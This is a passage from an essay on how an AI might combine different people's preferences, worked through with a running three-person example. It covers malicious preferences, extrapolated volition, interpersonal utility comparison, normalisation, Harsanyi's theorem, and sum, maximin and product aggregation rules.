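| | Ann's ratings of A, B, C | Totals for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1.0, 1.7, 2.0 | C |
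| Malice deleted | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 1.7, 2.0 | C |
| Malice deleted, then Ann's scale stretched back to run from 0 to 1 | 0.75, 1, 0 | 0.75, 2.3, 2.0 | B |

If the AI scales everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 before it removes the malice, C wins by 2.0 to 1.7. If it removes the malice first, B wins by 2.3 to 2.0.

There are reasons for either order. If the AI sets the scale first, Ann's remaining ratings span only 0.4 while Ben's span 1, so she has less influence than he does over the choice between B and C, even though that choice has nothing to do with her malice. Setting the scale afterwards gives her the influence she would have had if she had never hated Ben. But it also raises her preference for B over C from 0.4 to 1, although she cares no more about the difference than before. Ben then drops from 1 to 0.7 because the AI deleted Ann's wish to humiliate him.

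Harsanyi excludes Ann's hostile preferences in either order, but he doesn't specify which order is right or how much weight her other preferences should get. The answer depends partly on what the scales mean, which is a problem even when nobody is malicious.

The AI also needs to know that the 0.7 is malice. Ann's choices show only that A is her favourite, and she has a reason to say that she likes it for its parks. Dworkin saw a similar problem in democracies, because votes don't show how much of a voter's preference is personal and how much is external. According to Chang, Dworkin used this problem to argue for rights such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations. These rights prohibit in advance the kinds of decision that external preferences are likely to produce. An AI could have such rules too, and they would probably be more reliable than guesses about Ann's motives,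 but someone would have to write them.

### Whether reflection would remove cruelty

A supporter of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might hope to avoid filters. If people would no longer want to hurt anyone once they knew more and had thought longer, an AI acting on those later wishes would have no malicious preferences to filter out. Harsanyi didn't rely on that hope, since he excluded malice even from true preferences.

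In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka (2026) imagines that Putin controls a powerful AI, has everything he needs, and can make himself as wise and well informed as he likes. Habryka thinks the result would probably be a world full of flourishing beings. He doesn't claim that all minds converge on the same values, and he expects most animals and AI systems to end up with very different ones. He argues that people should fear a future without human values much more than one shaped by a human they despise.

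Habryka argues that much of what dictators do, such as crushing rivals and paying off cronies, is a means of keeping power, and a ruler with nothing to fear would not need to do it. He argues that rising to the top selects mainly for competence, so powerful people are less unusually cruel than their enemies believe. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Some might want to torture a personal enemy for ever, but he thinks very few would want to create trillions of copies of that enemy to torture too.

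The argument about means is persuasive for cruelty that serves a purpose, which should stop when the purpose disappears. But commenters on Habryka's post objected that some people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and that some believers might still want sinners to burn after learning that there is no God, because they had come to see hell as part of a just world. Another commenter described a man who hates Bob so compulsively that no amount of Bob's pain satisfies him. Habryka replied that this looked more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse. The commenter answered that such a man might notice that reflection could soften him, and arrange the process to protect his hatred. Habryka put the chance that Putin actively enjoys torture at about 3%. Nobody in the exchange had data on which preferences survive ideal reflection, and it is hard to see how anyone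 could get it.

A reply posted in May 2026, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, argues that what a person ends up valuing may depend on whether they first gain knowledge or the power to edit their own mind. If Hitler first learned economics, sociology and psychology, for example, he might discover that the problems he blamed on the Jews had other causes, and stop hating them. But if he could edit his own mind first, he might make his Nazi ideals permanent before learning anything that would change them. Putting knowledge first seems better, but a biased person may misread what they learn, and removing the bias is already a form of self-editing.

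One commenter answered that this reply misunderstands CEV, because Yudkowsky's proposal considers all the paths that reflection might take. If the paths lead to different values, that counts as "spread", and the AI looks for what they have in common. The AI would then not act on the values of whichever version of Hitler happened to emerge, but it could still act on a hatred that survived every path.

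*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others after reflection. Commenters guessed lower, and one put the figure at about 1% of the population and perhaps 10% of those who reach supreme power. These figures are impressions, and they depend on what counts as malice. When a commenter asked whether the estimate included people who value justice for its own sake, the reply was that proportionate punishment is fair and eternal torture for unbelief is monstrous, with a grey area in between. Even forecasting how many people would remain cruel therefore requires a moral judgment that reflection was supposed to make unnecessary.

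Habryka's optimism would not remove the need for a filter either. He accepts that Bob might suffer forever and still judges the future good because so many others would flourish. Much like the victim at the start of this section, Bob is outweighed by a large number of other people, though most of them take no pleasure in his pain. One commenter would prefer no future to a paradise in which one person suffers for as long as physically possible. People who think nobody should be able to have Bob tormented, whatever they offer in return, will want a rule against it, however rare such wishes are.

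Extrapolating all of humanity should be safer than extrapolating one dictator. The May reply suggests that kind people would choose good things for everyone, while selfish people might not object as long as they were left alone. But this depends on how the AI combines their wishes. Suppose it made people bargain, and let a randomly chosen person decide everything if the talks failed. If 2% of people would create a hell that everyone else rates at −100, and the other 98% would create a world that everyone else rates at 1, failed talks have an expected value of −1.02 for an ordinary person. The 98% would then have a reason to accept a deal worse than an empty universe, which they rate at 0, because the 2% want something so terrible.

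## Comparing the strength of preferences between people

Nearly all the totals for Ann, Ben and Cal so far use a scale on which each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. On that scale, Ann gains as much from getting A instead of C as Ben gains from getting C instead of A. But the table would look the same if Ann cared a great deal about the choice and Ben hardly minded, or the reverse. To add up their preferences, an AI needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's preference is stronger or weaker than another's.

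### What Ann's gambles reveal

The AI can learn more from Ann's attitude to gambles than from her ranking. Squaring her numbers for A, B and C to get 1, 0.16 and 0 would keep the ranking, but the AI would then wrongly predict that she would swap B for a gamble with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C.

Her gambles leave only the zero and the unit open. If U is one utility function for Ann, then so is

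aU + b

for any number b and any positive number a. Multiplying by a and adding b changes the average value of a gamble in the same way as the value of a sure thing, so everything keeps its order. No other change is possible, because once A and C have numbers, Ann's gambles fix the number for every other option.

The added constant b is harmless unless the AI also decides who is born. The multiplier a is the problem, because we could multiply Ann's utility numbers by k and leave everyone else's unchanged.

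| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | k | 0.4k | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | k | 1.3 + 0.4k | 2 |

Option C has the highest total if k is below 1.75, B does if k is between 1.75 and about 2.17, and A does if k is higher. Ann makes the same choices whether k is 1 or 100, so an AI could know all three people's rankings, and every gamble each of them would accept, and still not know which option has the highest total.

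Greaves and Lederman explain in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) that the idea of a preference itself makes comparisons between people difficult. A theory based on preferences starts with a separate ranking for each person, and nothing obviously connects one ranking to another. Greaves and Lederman distinguish comparisons of level (Ann is better off under A than Ben is under C) from comparisons of units (Ann gains more from A than Ben loses). To sum preferences over a fixed group, the AI needs only comparisons of units.

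### Robbins and his critics

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprinted note from 1938, the economist Lionel Robbins (1997) explained how he came to think that matching people's units is a value judgement and so not part of economic science. His earlier *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* had criticised a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound matters less to a person the more money he has, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one must raise total utility. The premise is about one person at different levels of wealth, but the conclusion compares two people, and Robbins thought that no observation could justify that step. In the 1938 note he recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove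 him wrong.

When Robbins thought about politics, he was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction. He only wanted economists to admit that this assumption was an ethical one, and he called the practical implications of his disagreement with his critics "very slender". Mises Wire, an outlet for the Austrian school of economics, points out that he did not call comparisons of utility between people meaningless, though people often credit him with a more extreme view than he held. Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard went further than Robbins and held that utility has no units, so nobody can legitimately say that a dollar gives a poor man more utility than it gives Jeff Bezos.

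Governments haven't waited for proof that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared before making policy. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* starts from the odd fact that economists accepted progressive taxes and national insurance while rejecting the comparisons that seem to justify them. It sorts economists into those who thought comparisons were value judgements and had no place in policy, those who thought they were value judgements but used them anyway, and those who considered them part of science.

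A defender of the scientific view can point out that these judgements are ordinary. *Remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls Robbins's scepticism "a species of solipsism", the doctrine that one can know only one's own mind, and argues that comparisons are as open to objective reasoning as any other judgements. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons are true. For example, if Donald gives $5 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain.

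The critics seem right about cases like this. Someone who can't tell whether a broken leg hurts one child more than a stubbed toe hurts another is missing a fact, and a moral theory would not help. But the easy cases involve very large differences. In the table, the winner changes when k moves from 1.7 to 1.8, and everyday insight into other people is far less precise than that.

### Putting everyone on a common scale

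A designer might avoid the dispute by adopting a normalisation, a rule for putting different people's utility functions on a common scale. Greaves and Lederman call this approach structuralist because it bases the comparison on the structure of each person's preferences. They think it is more promising than the method they mainly discuss, which is covered later in this section.

The base table uses range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. A designer might choose it because they believe everyone has the same amount at stake, which is a factual claim and probably false. Or they might think fairness requires treating people as if this were true, which is a moral claim.

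The method's result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the engineers add option D, which would flood the town where Ben and Cal live. On their old scales they both rate it −1, while Ann minds it no more than C. Each person's scale must now run from their worst option on the new list to their best.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
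| Cal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.0 | 0 |

B now beats C, although nobody wants D or has changed their mind about the other three. If Ben and Cal had rated the flood at −1.5, A would have won. So a designer who normalises by range must also decide how many terrible options the AI should consider before it sets the scale.

Variance normalisation uses all of a person's numbers instead of only the highest and lowest. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average, and the method stretches or shrinks each person's scale until everyone has the same variance. In the base table, Ben's numbers spread slightly more than the others', so his scale shrinks by about 2% relative to theirs. The totals are about 1.00 for A, 1.69 for B and 1.98 for C, so C still wins. Adding the flood to the list changes the winner to B under this method too.

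Range and variance normalisation can give different answers when one person's preferences are concentrated and another's are spread out. Suppose there are ten options. Fay loves one of them and is indifferent among the other nine, while Gus likes five equally and dislikes five equally. Range normalisation makes the gap between each person's higher- and lower-ranked options 1 for both. Variance normalisation makes it about 3.3 for Fay and 2 for Gus. If Gus dislikes Fay's favourite, it ties with the options he likes under range normalisation and beats them under variance normalisation.

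This treats influence as a budget that Fay has saved for the one thing she cares about. The structuralist work that Greaves and Lederman cite includes a 2014 manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord on using variance to compare moral theories. A budget is also a reasonable way to think about fairness between people, but so is counting Fay and Gus equally in any dispute between them.

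Greaves and Lederman illustrate structuralism with a simpler method, which scores each option by its position in a person's ranking and measures the gap between two options by the difference in position. With 3 points for a favourite, 2 for the middle option and 1 for the worst, A gets a total of 5, B gets 6 and C wins with 7. This method ignores the information from the gambles, and its result depends heavily on how the designer describes the options. Suppose B comes in three versions that differ only in the colour of the town hall's front door, and everyone slightly prefers green to blue and blue to red. There are now five options, so a favourite gets 5 points, and B with a green door beats C by 12 points to 11.

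### Money, consistency and brain signals

Other methods use a yardstick that people share, such as money. If Ann would pay up to $3,000 to have A instead of C, and Ben and Cal would each pay up to $1,000 to have C instead of A, then k appears to be 3 and A wins. But Ann may just be richer. Proponents of the "new welfare economics" that followed Robbins tried to avoid interpersonal comparisons by asking whether the winners from a policy could afford to compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman argue that this test still relies on a highly implausible comparison, because it amounts to assuming that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everybody's well-being.

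An AI that learns from behaviour might look at how consistently people choose. In the standard model of imperfect choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to

exp(β × utility)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. Suppose Ann picks A over C 95% of the time, and Ben and Cal each pick C over A 73% of the time. If all three have the same β, the gap in Ann's utilities is about three times theirs, so A wins again. But the data reveal only β multiplied by utility. Ann may care no more than the others and simply pay more attention to what she is doing, in which case her β is three times theirs, k is 1 and C wins. Watching her for longer would not tell the AI which explanation is right, since both predict exactly the same choices.

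Pulse rates and brain scans may not measure the strength of a preference, even though they seem more objective, because a preference need not come with any particular feeling. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists, who think well-being consists of pleasurable experience, can compare people by the similarity of their brain states. That is a sensible approach to pleasure, but it can miss whether people get what they want. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines a "Fakespeare" who has exactly Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great art, but whose plays are junk. Fakespeare's brain could match Shakespeare's for their whole lives, even though only Shakespeare got what he wanted.

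Researchers would also have to decide which signal to measure. If Ann's pulse rises twice as much as Ben's, she might care twice as much, or she might be less fit. To find a signal that tracks strength of preference, researchers would need cases where they already knew whose preference was stronger. They could start with easy ones, such as the broken leg and the stubbed toe, and a measure that ranked those correctly would deserve some trust. Applying it to Ann and Ben assumes that the same signal indicates the same strength of preference in different brains, which is more a scientific assumption than a moral one. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a hen or a digital mind.

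### Would you rather be Ann or Ben?

Harsanyi thought that we could compare the strength of different people's preferences by "imaginative empathy", which means imagining ourselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, education and background. Cal might have an ordinary preference for C over A in his own life. He would have an extended preference if he preferred being Ann under A, with Ann's tastes, to being Ben under C, with Ben's tastes.

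Extended preferences over gambles would determine k. Suppose Cal has to choose between A, which is good for Ann, and C, which is good for Ben, knowing that he will then have a one-third chance of becoming Ann and a two-thirds chance of becoming Ben. If Cal is indifferent, a one-third chance of Ann's gain is worth as much to him as a two-thirds chance of Ben's, so Ann's gain must be twice as large. If Cal's own gain is the same size as Ben's, k is 2 and B wins.

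Adler identifies two assumptions behind this method. The first is that choices between gambles measure only well-being. A cautious judge might refuse any risk of a miserable life, even for a larger expected gain in well-being, so his answer would partly reflect his dislike of risk. The second is that everyone would give the same answer. If Ann's answer implies that k is 3 and Ben's implies that it is 1, someone has to decide whose answer to use.

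Harsanyi argued that everyone would rank fully described lives the same way, because differences in taste have causes. If one person would choose a life of adventure with the tastes to suit it, and another a quiet life with the tastes to suit that, he thought they would disagree only because the descriptions left out the genes and upbringing that produced those tastes.

Greaves and Lederman reply with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values learning above money and wants to be an academic, while Neil values money above learning and wants to be a banker. Whatever caused Olga's values also causes her to prefer an academic's career, tastes and upbringing, taken together, to a banker's. Including those causes in the description of each life doesn't stop them from influencing her preference.

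Olga and Neil also disagree about whether it is good to satisfy a banker's tastes. Olga may think so little of what bankers want that, even if she had a banker's tastes, she would rather work in a university and have them frustrated than work in a bank and have them satisfied. Neil, who has those tastes, disagrees. If the AI relies on Olga's judgement, it may conclude that Neil is better off in a job he doesn't want, and so fail to satisfy his preferences.

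Greaves and Lederman show that such disagreements can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer option X to option Y for their own lives. But everyone, including Ann and Ben, would rather be Ann under Y than Ben under X, and Ben under Y than Ann under X. Respecting all these preferences gives a circular ranking, in which Ann under X is better off than Ann under Y, who is better off than Ben under X, who is better off than Ben under Y, who is better off than Ann under X.

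Harsanyi's theory can avoid this if rational people always accept each person's own ranking of their own possible lives. One way to secure that is to assume that fully informed, rational people know which lives are better, wherever there is a fact about it, and prefer them. But then a single dissenter among them would show that there is no such fact. If one rational, fully informed citizen in a whole country considered education a curse, a life with more education would be neither better than the same life with less, nor worse, nor equally good, and almost nobody could be compared with anybody else.

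On a stricter theory, fully informed and rational people would agree about everything. At least one of Olga and Neil must then be irrational, although neither is mistaken about the facts of academic life or banking. Greaves and Lederman also find this theory circular, since preferences count as rational if they match what is better, and what is better depends on what rational people prefer.

They do not conclude that Robbins was right, because they think it obvious that some comparisons are true. In their view, a preference theory that can't account for these comparisons should be abandoned. They also suggest that strength of desire might be a basic fact about people, as it seems to be when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Then k would have a true value, but the idea is largely unexplored, and an AI would still need a way to find that value.

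### Adler's sympathetic spectators

Adler wants to defend extended preferences by dropping the empathy. He considers Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980 who is asked whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. He doubts that the question makes sense, because nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC. (Greaves and Lederman think this worry is mistaken, since a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.) Sue might also answer for reasons other than who is better off. For example, someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer being a criminal in prison to being one who escaped, although the one who escaped is probably better off.

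In Adler's version, Sue asks what she would want for Cleopatra out of care for Cleopatra alone, rather than imagining being her. Sue can use this method to compare two ways Cleopatra's life could go, but not to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's, because nobody can care only about one person and only about another at the same time. For that comparison, Adler asks Sue to judge directly who is better off, using the same ideas about well-being that guide her sympathy.

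Defining well-being through judgements about well-being sounds circular, but Adler answers that it is no worse than defining red objects as those that look red to normal observers. He admits that his account is "not value-free". Sue may think health matters more for Cleopatra's well-being than Cleopatra herself thinks, and Adler leaves open whether to require Sue to defer to Cleopatra. Greaves and Lederman add that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so Adler's account no longer compares people using preferences alone.

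For cases where the judges disagree, Adler considers a "Pooling Rule", under which one life is at least as good as another only if every judge thinks so. A similar rule for the size of Ann's stake would often be good enough. If every judge puts k somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, C is better on all their estimates, and the AI can pick C without an exact figure. If their estimates run from 1.5 to 2.5, each option is better on some of them, and the rule gives no answer. Adler concedes that critics may think the rule treats lives as incomparable too readily. An adviser is right to be reluctant to rank people on disputed evidence, but an AI that has to act will need another way to choose when the judges are split.

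### A monster and a man who hardly cares

Even if an AI could measure the raw strength of everyone's preferences, maximising the total could lead it to sacrifice everyone to a single being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined such a being, a utility monster, which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Ann becomes a utility monster if k is 1,000. A then wins with 1,000, against 401.3 for B and 2 for C, and Ann would lose only if more than a thousand people with Cal's preferences opposed her.

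Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine such a being, which is a fair reason not to rely on intuition in so strange a case. People who try may picture an unusually greedy man, and their outrage at him is weak evidence about a creature whose life is a thousand times richer than theirs. Someone can also accept that Ann's preference is a thousand times stronger but deny that it deserves a thousand times the weight. Sen and Williams distinguish the view that something matters only if somebody wants it from the view that it matters in proportion to how much they want it, and the first does not imply the second. So even if Robbins was wrong and k is an ordinary fact, using it as a weight requires a further moral assumption.

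Normalisation prevents the monster from taking over, but it gives too much influence to people who hardly care what happens. Suppose the group also includes Hal, who is indifferent between A and C and likes B very slightly better because it has a prettier logo. Range normalisation gives him ratings of 0, 1 and 0, so B beats C by 2.7 to 2.0, and Ben and Cal lose their favourite because of Hal's slight preference. If Hal's ratings had kept something like their real size, say 0, 0.01 and 0, C would have won by 2.0 to 1.71. Variance normalisation also picks B. Hal would have had no influence if he had been completely indifferent, but the faintest preference gives him as much as Ann.

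The best fix is probably to measure everyone's preferences on a longer scale, from the worst life they could have to the best. Hal's interest in the logo then counts for almost nothing. We can use gambles to measure the other preferences on this scale. Suppose that, for Ann, getting A instead of C is worth a 20-percentage-point increase in her chance of the best life rather than the worst, while for Ben and Cal, getting C instead of A is worth 10 points each. Then k is 2, and B wins with a total of 0.21, against 0.20 for each of the other options.

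This method still assumes that the distance from the worst life to the best is the same for everybody. It gives the utility monster no more weight than an ordinary person, and it exaggerates the concerns of someone who takes even disaster calmly. Robbins's Brahmin would say that it understates his preferences too, by a factor of ten. Most people would answer that his life matters no more than the untouchable's, however happy he is capable of being, which is a good answer but also a moral judgment.

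## Weights and rules for combining preferences

Once an AI has everyone's preferences on one scale, it needs an aggregation rule to combine them into a single choice. So far, Ann's, Ben's and Cal's ratings have mostly been added together. Adding is one of several possible rules, and its defenders have to explain why an AI should use it, even though it looks like plain arithmetic.

Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of treating social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. The idea had fared badly under economists' criticism, and Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with any mathematical function that a person's own ethical judgements favoured. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that a few modest-looking premises imply that social welfare is such a sum.

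### Harsanyi's theorem

Applied to an AI, the premises are these:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so each person has a utility function of the kind described earlier.
2. The AI's own ranking of gambles obeys the same axioms.
3. Everyone agrees about the probabilities.
4. The AI respects unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, the AI ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for somebody, the AI ranks it higher.

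The conclusion is that the AI must rank options by a weighted sum:

AI's utility = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Ben's weight × Ben's utility) + …

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, sketch a proof for two people that uses almost no mathematics. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate outcomes from 0 (their worst) to 1 (their best), and the AI can give Ann something she rates at 0.4 and Ben something he rates at 0.7. The next step is to compare two ways of tossing a coin.

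| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann 0.4, Ben 0.7 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Apart | Ann 0.4, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 0.7 |

1. Ann has a 50% chance of her 0.4 either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of his 0.7. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so the AI must rank the tosses equally.
2. The AI's utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for heads and tails. If it assigns 0 to the outcome where both people get their worst, the equality means that its utility for giving Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.7 together is the utility of giving Ann her 0.4 alone plus the utility of giving Ben his 0.7 alone.
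3. Ann is indifferent between her 0.4 for certain and a 40% chance of her best outcome. Ben gets his worst outcome in both cases, so the AI must be indifferent too. Giving Ann her 0.4 alone is therefore worth 0.4 times whatever the AI assigns to giving her the best while Ben has the worst. That number is Ann's weight.
4. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the AI's utility for the pair is 0.4 times Ann's weight plus 0.7 times Ben's.

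The result is striking because none of the premises mentions adding people's utilities. It comes from the way probabilities add, together with the demand for unanimity. (The sketch assumes that the AI can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem survives without this assumption, but that more than one set of weights may then fit.)

### What the theorem leaves open

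Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Raising Ann's weight has the same effect as raising k, the multiplier on her utilities in the last section. As her weight rises, the winner changes from C to B and then to A. So each of the three options is the right choice for some AI that meets all the conditions.

Multiplying a person's ratings has the same effect on the totals as multiplying their weight. Ratings of 10, 4 and 0 with a weight of 0.1 add as much to each total as ratings of 1, 0.4 and 0 with a weight of 1. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone has matched people's scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the weights can always be built into the choice of scales. An engineer who wanted Ann to win could triple her ratings and still truthfully say that everybody's weight was 1.

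Equal treatment requires another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Given the rest of the theorem, this puts everybody on the same scale. The principle is attractive, but it is a moral assumption, and applying it requires knowing when one person is as well off as another. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against his best-known critics but agrees that his theorems establish at most a utilitarianism with unknown weights.

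### Fairness and the coin toss

Harsanyi's premises have also met several objections about fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised one in 1967. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates it with a single kidney and two patients who need it equally. If either patient gets the kidney, the total utility is 1. If a coin toss decides, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5 and the total is still 1, so an AI that adds utilities has no reason to toss the coin. Most people would think the toss fairer than giving the kidney to the patient whose name comes first alphabetically.

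An AI that preferred the toss would violate premise 2, because expected utility theory implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them. A defender can answer that the patients care about how the decision is made, so the description of each outcome should include whether they had a fair chance. The sum would then favour the toss. But this answer fails if the patients don't care, and anyone who still thinks they are owed a fair chance would then have to reject premise 2.

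Egalitarians can object to premise 4, as the two coin tosses in the proof show. In the first toss, Ann and Ben win or lose together, so they end up fairly close to each other. In the second, only one of them wins, so one always gets the worst outcome while the other does better. Someone who values equality in itself could reasonably prefer the first toss, even though each person's chances are the same in both. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition as applied to gambles. Premise 4 therefore excludes a moral view that many people hold, though it looked like the most innocent step in the proof.

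Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities derived from people's attitudes to gambles, and these utilities may not be proportional to how well people's lives go. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of cautious people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have the same total well-being as one with ten and one with none, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. An AI adding these utilities would give priority to people who are badly off, and so follow a rival to utilitarianism.

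Greaves replies to Sen that "well-being" had no precise unit before modern decision theory, so Harsanyi had no independent quantity to get wrong. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) instead start from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk and assume that it can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then gives a weighted version of the utilitarian sum, so this answer also leaves the weights undetermined.

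A designer who cares only about preferences might not object to this, since the goal never mentioned well-being, but how the AI treats inequality would still depend on how cautious people are with their own lives. That seems odd, because Ann may willingly gamble her own comfort without thinking it fair for Ben to lose his so that Cal can gain.

### When people disagree about the facts

Premise 3 is the least realistic, because people disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Two papers that Russell co-wrote show what this disagreement implies for an AI. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

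If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 90% of 30, which is 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour to sharing.

No fixed weights can produce the bet. Whatever the colour, Bob gets the cake if Alice has less than a third of the total weight, they share it if she has between one third and two thirds, and she gets it all if she has more. Critch and Russell prove that every policy with fixed weights, including those that break ties by colour, looks worse than the bet to at least one of them.

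*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the rule that replaces fixed weights. The AI judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability those beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight is multiplied by 0.9 and his by 0.1. She now has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

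They tested this in a simulated frozen lake, a small grid with a separate goal square for each of two people. One person believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the other believed that a move failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then turned towards the first person's after eight successful moves in a row. In the slippery world, its first move failed. The first person had believed this was impossible, so their weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to the second person's goal.

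This rule seems fair enough as a contract between two companies that know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It is harder to accept as a way to serve humanity, because people who predict badly would lose influence over everything, including matters on which they had made no mistake. Someone raised on state propaganda, for example, would have less say about her own housing because she was wrong about the harvest. She never agreed to bet her influence on the harvest, so an AI that applied the rule would be making that bet for her and holding her to it.

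The AI could instead use its own best estimate of the probabilities, much as it corrected Cal's mistake about the hospital. It would then split the cake, which both Alice and Bob think worse than the bet. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for overriding people in this way, which holds that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a society can respect unanimous preferences about gambles, or it can respect unanimous preferences about outcomes and form its own view of the odds. It can do both when the probabilities are given, but not when people have to judge them. A designer then has to pick one or find a compromise.

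### Sum, maximin and product

A designer who rejects one of Harsanyi's premises can use other rules. Maximin selects the option in which the worst-off person does best. The Nash product multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | C |
| Maximin (lowest rating) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Product | 0 | 0.168 | 0 | B |

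The sum reflects utilitarianism, which counts a gain the same whoever gets it, so Ben's and Cal's gains can make up for Ann's loss. Maximin reflects the view, associated with Rawls, that society should be judged by how it treats its worst-off member. The product favours options that leave nobody with very little, and it reflects contractualism, which looks for arrangements that everyone could agree to. Maximin and the product also both favour the coin toss for the kidney if the AI applies them to the patients' expected utilities, because both rules rank 0.5 for each patient above 1 for one and 0 for the other.

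Each of these rules has implications that are hard to accept. Maximizing the sum can require sacrificing one person to benefit many others. Maximin would require taking almost everything from a million comfortable people to raise the worst-off person from 0.10 to 0.11, as long as nobody ended up below 0.11. Under the product, an option scores 0 if it leaves even one person at 0, however much it benefits everyone else.

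They also need different information. Multiplying Ann's ratings by 100 multiplies all three products by 100, so B still wins. A designer who shares Robbins's doubts about comparing people might like the product because it makes k irrelevant. But the product needs a meaningful zero for each person. If everyone's ratings go up by 1, C still has the highest sum, but the products become 2.0 for A, 3.8 for B and 4.0 for C, so the winner by product changes from B to C.

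Bargaining theory sets each person's zero at what they get if there is no agreement, so someone has to decide where the bargaining starts. If C is already in place, Ben and Cal have their favourite and no reason to accept anything else. Starting from the status quo therefore protects the people who already benefit from it.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a formula that covers all three rules with one adjustable number, α. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives the product, and as α grows without limit the formula approaches maximin. A higher α means the AI avoids inequality more strongly. For Ann, Ben and Cal, B ranks above C once α is above about 0.3. Their ratings don't determine α. The AI could ask them what α should be, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers.

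Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that choosing an aggregation procedure is "a normative decision in its own right". (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.) They add that handing moral questions to a collective procedure makes those questions less visible. The table supports them, since a designer who writes "sum" in one line of code has decided that Ann gets nothing.

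### What people call the best compromise

Moore and colleagues suspected that researchers use sums because adding seems theory-neutral, and they tested whether ordinary people agree with the results. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or add years of life, and the size of the benefit would differ between groups. Participants had to choose "the best compromise".

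In one scenario, proposal one saves the three groups $51, $1 and $1 on a medical visit, proposal two saves them $1, $101 and $101, and proposal three saves everyone $51. Proposal two has the highest sum, $203 compared with $153 for proposal three, but proposal three has by far the highest product.

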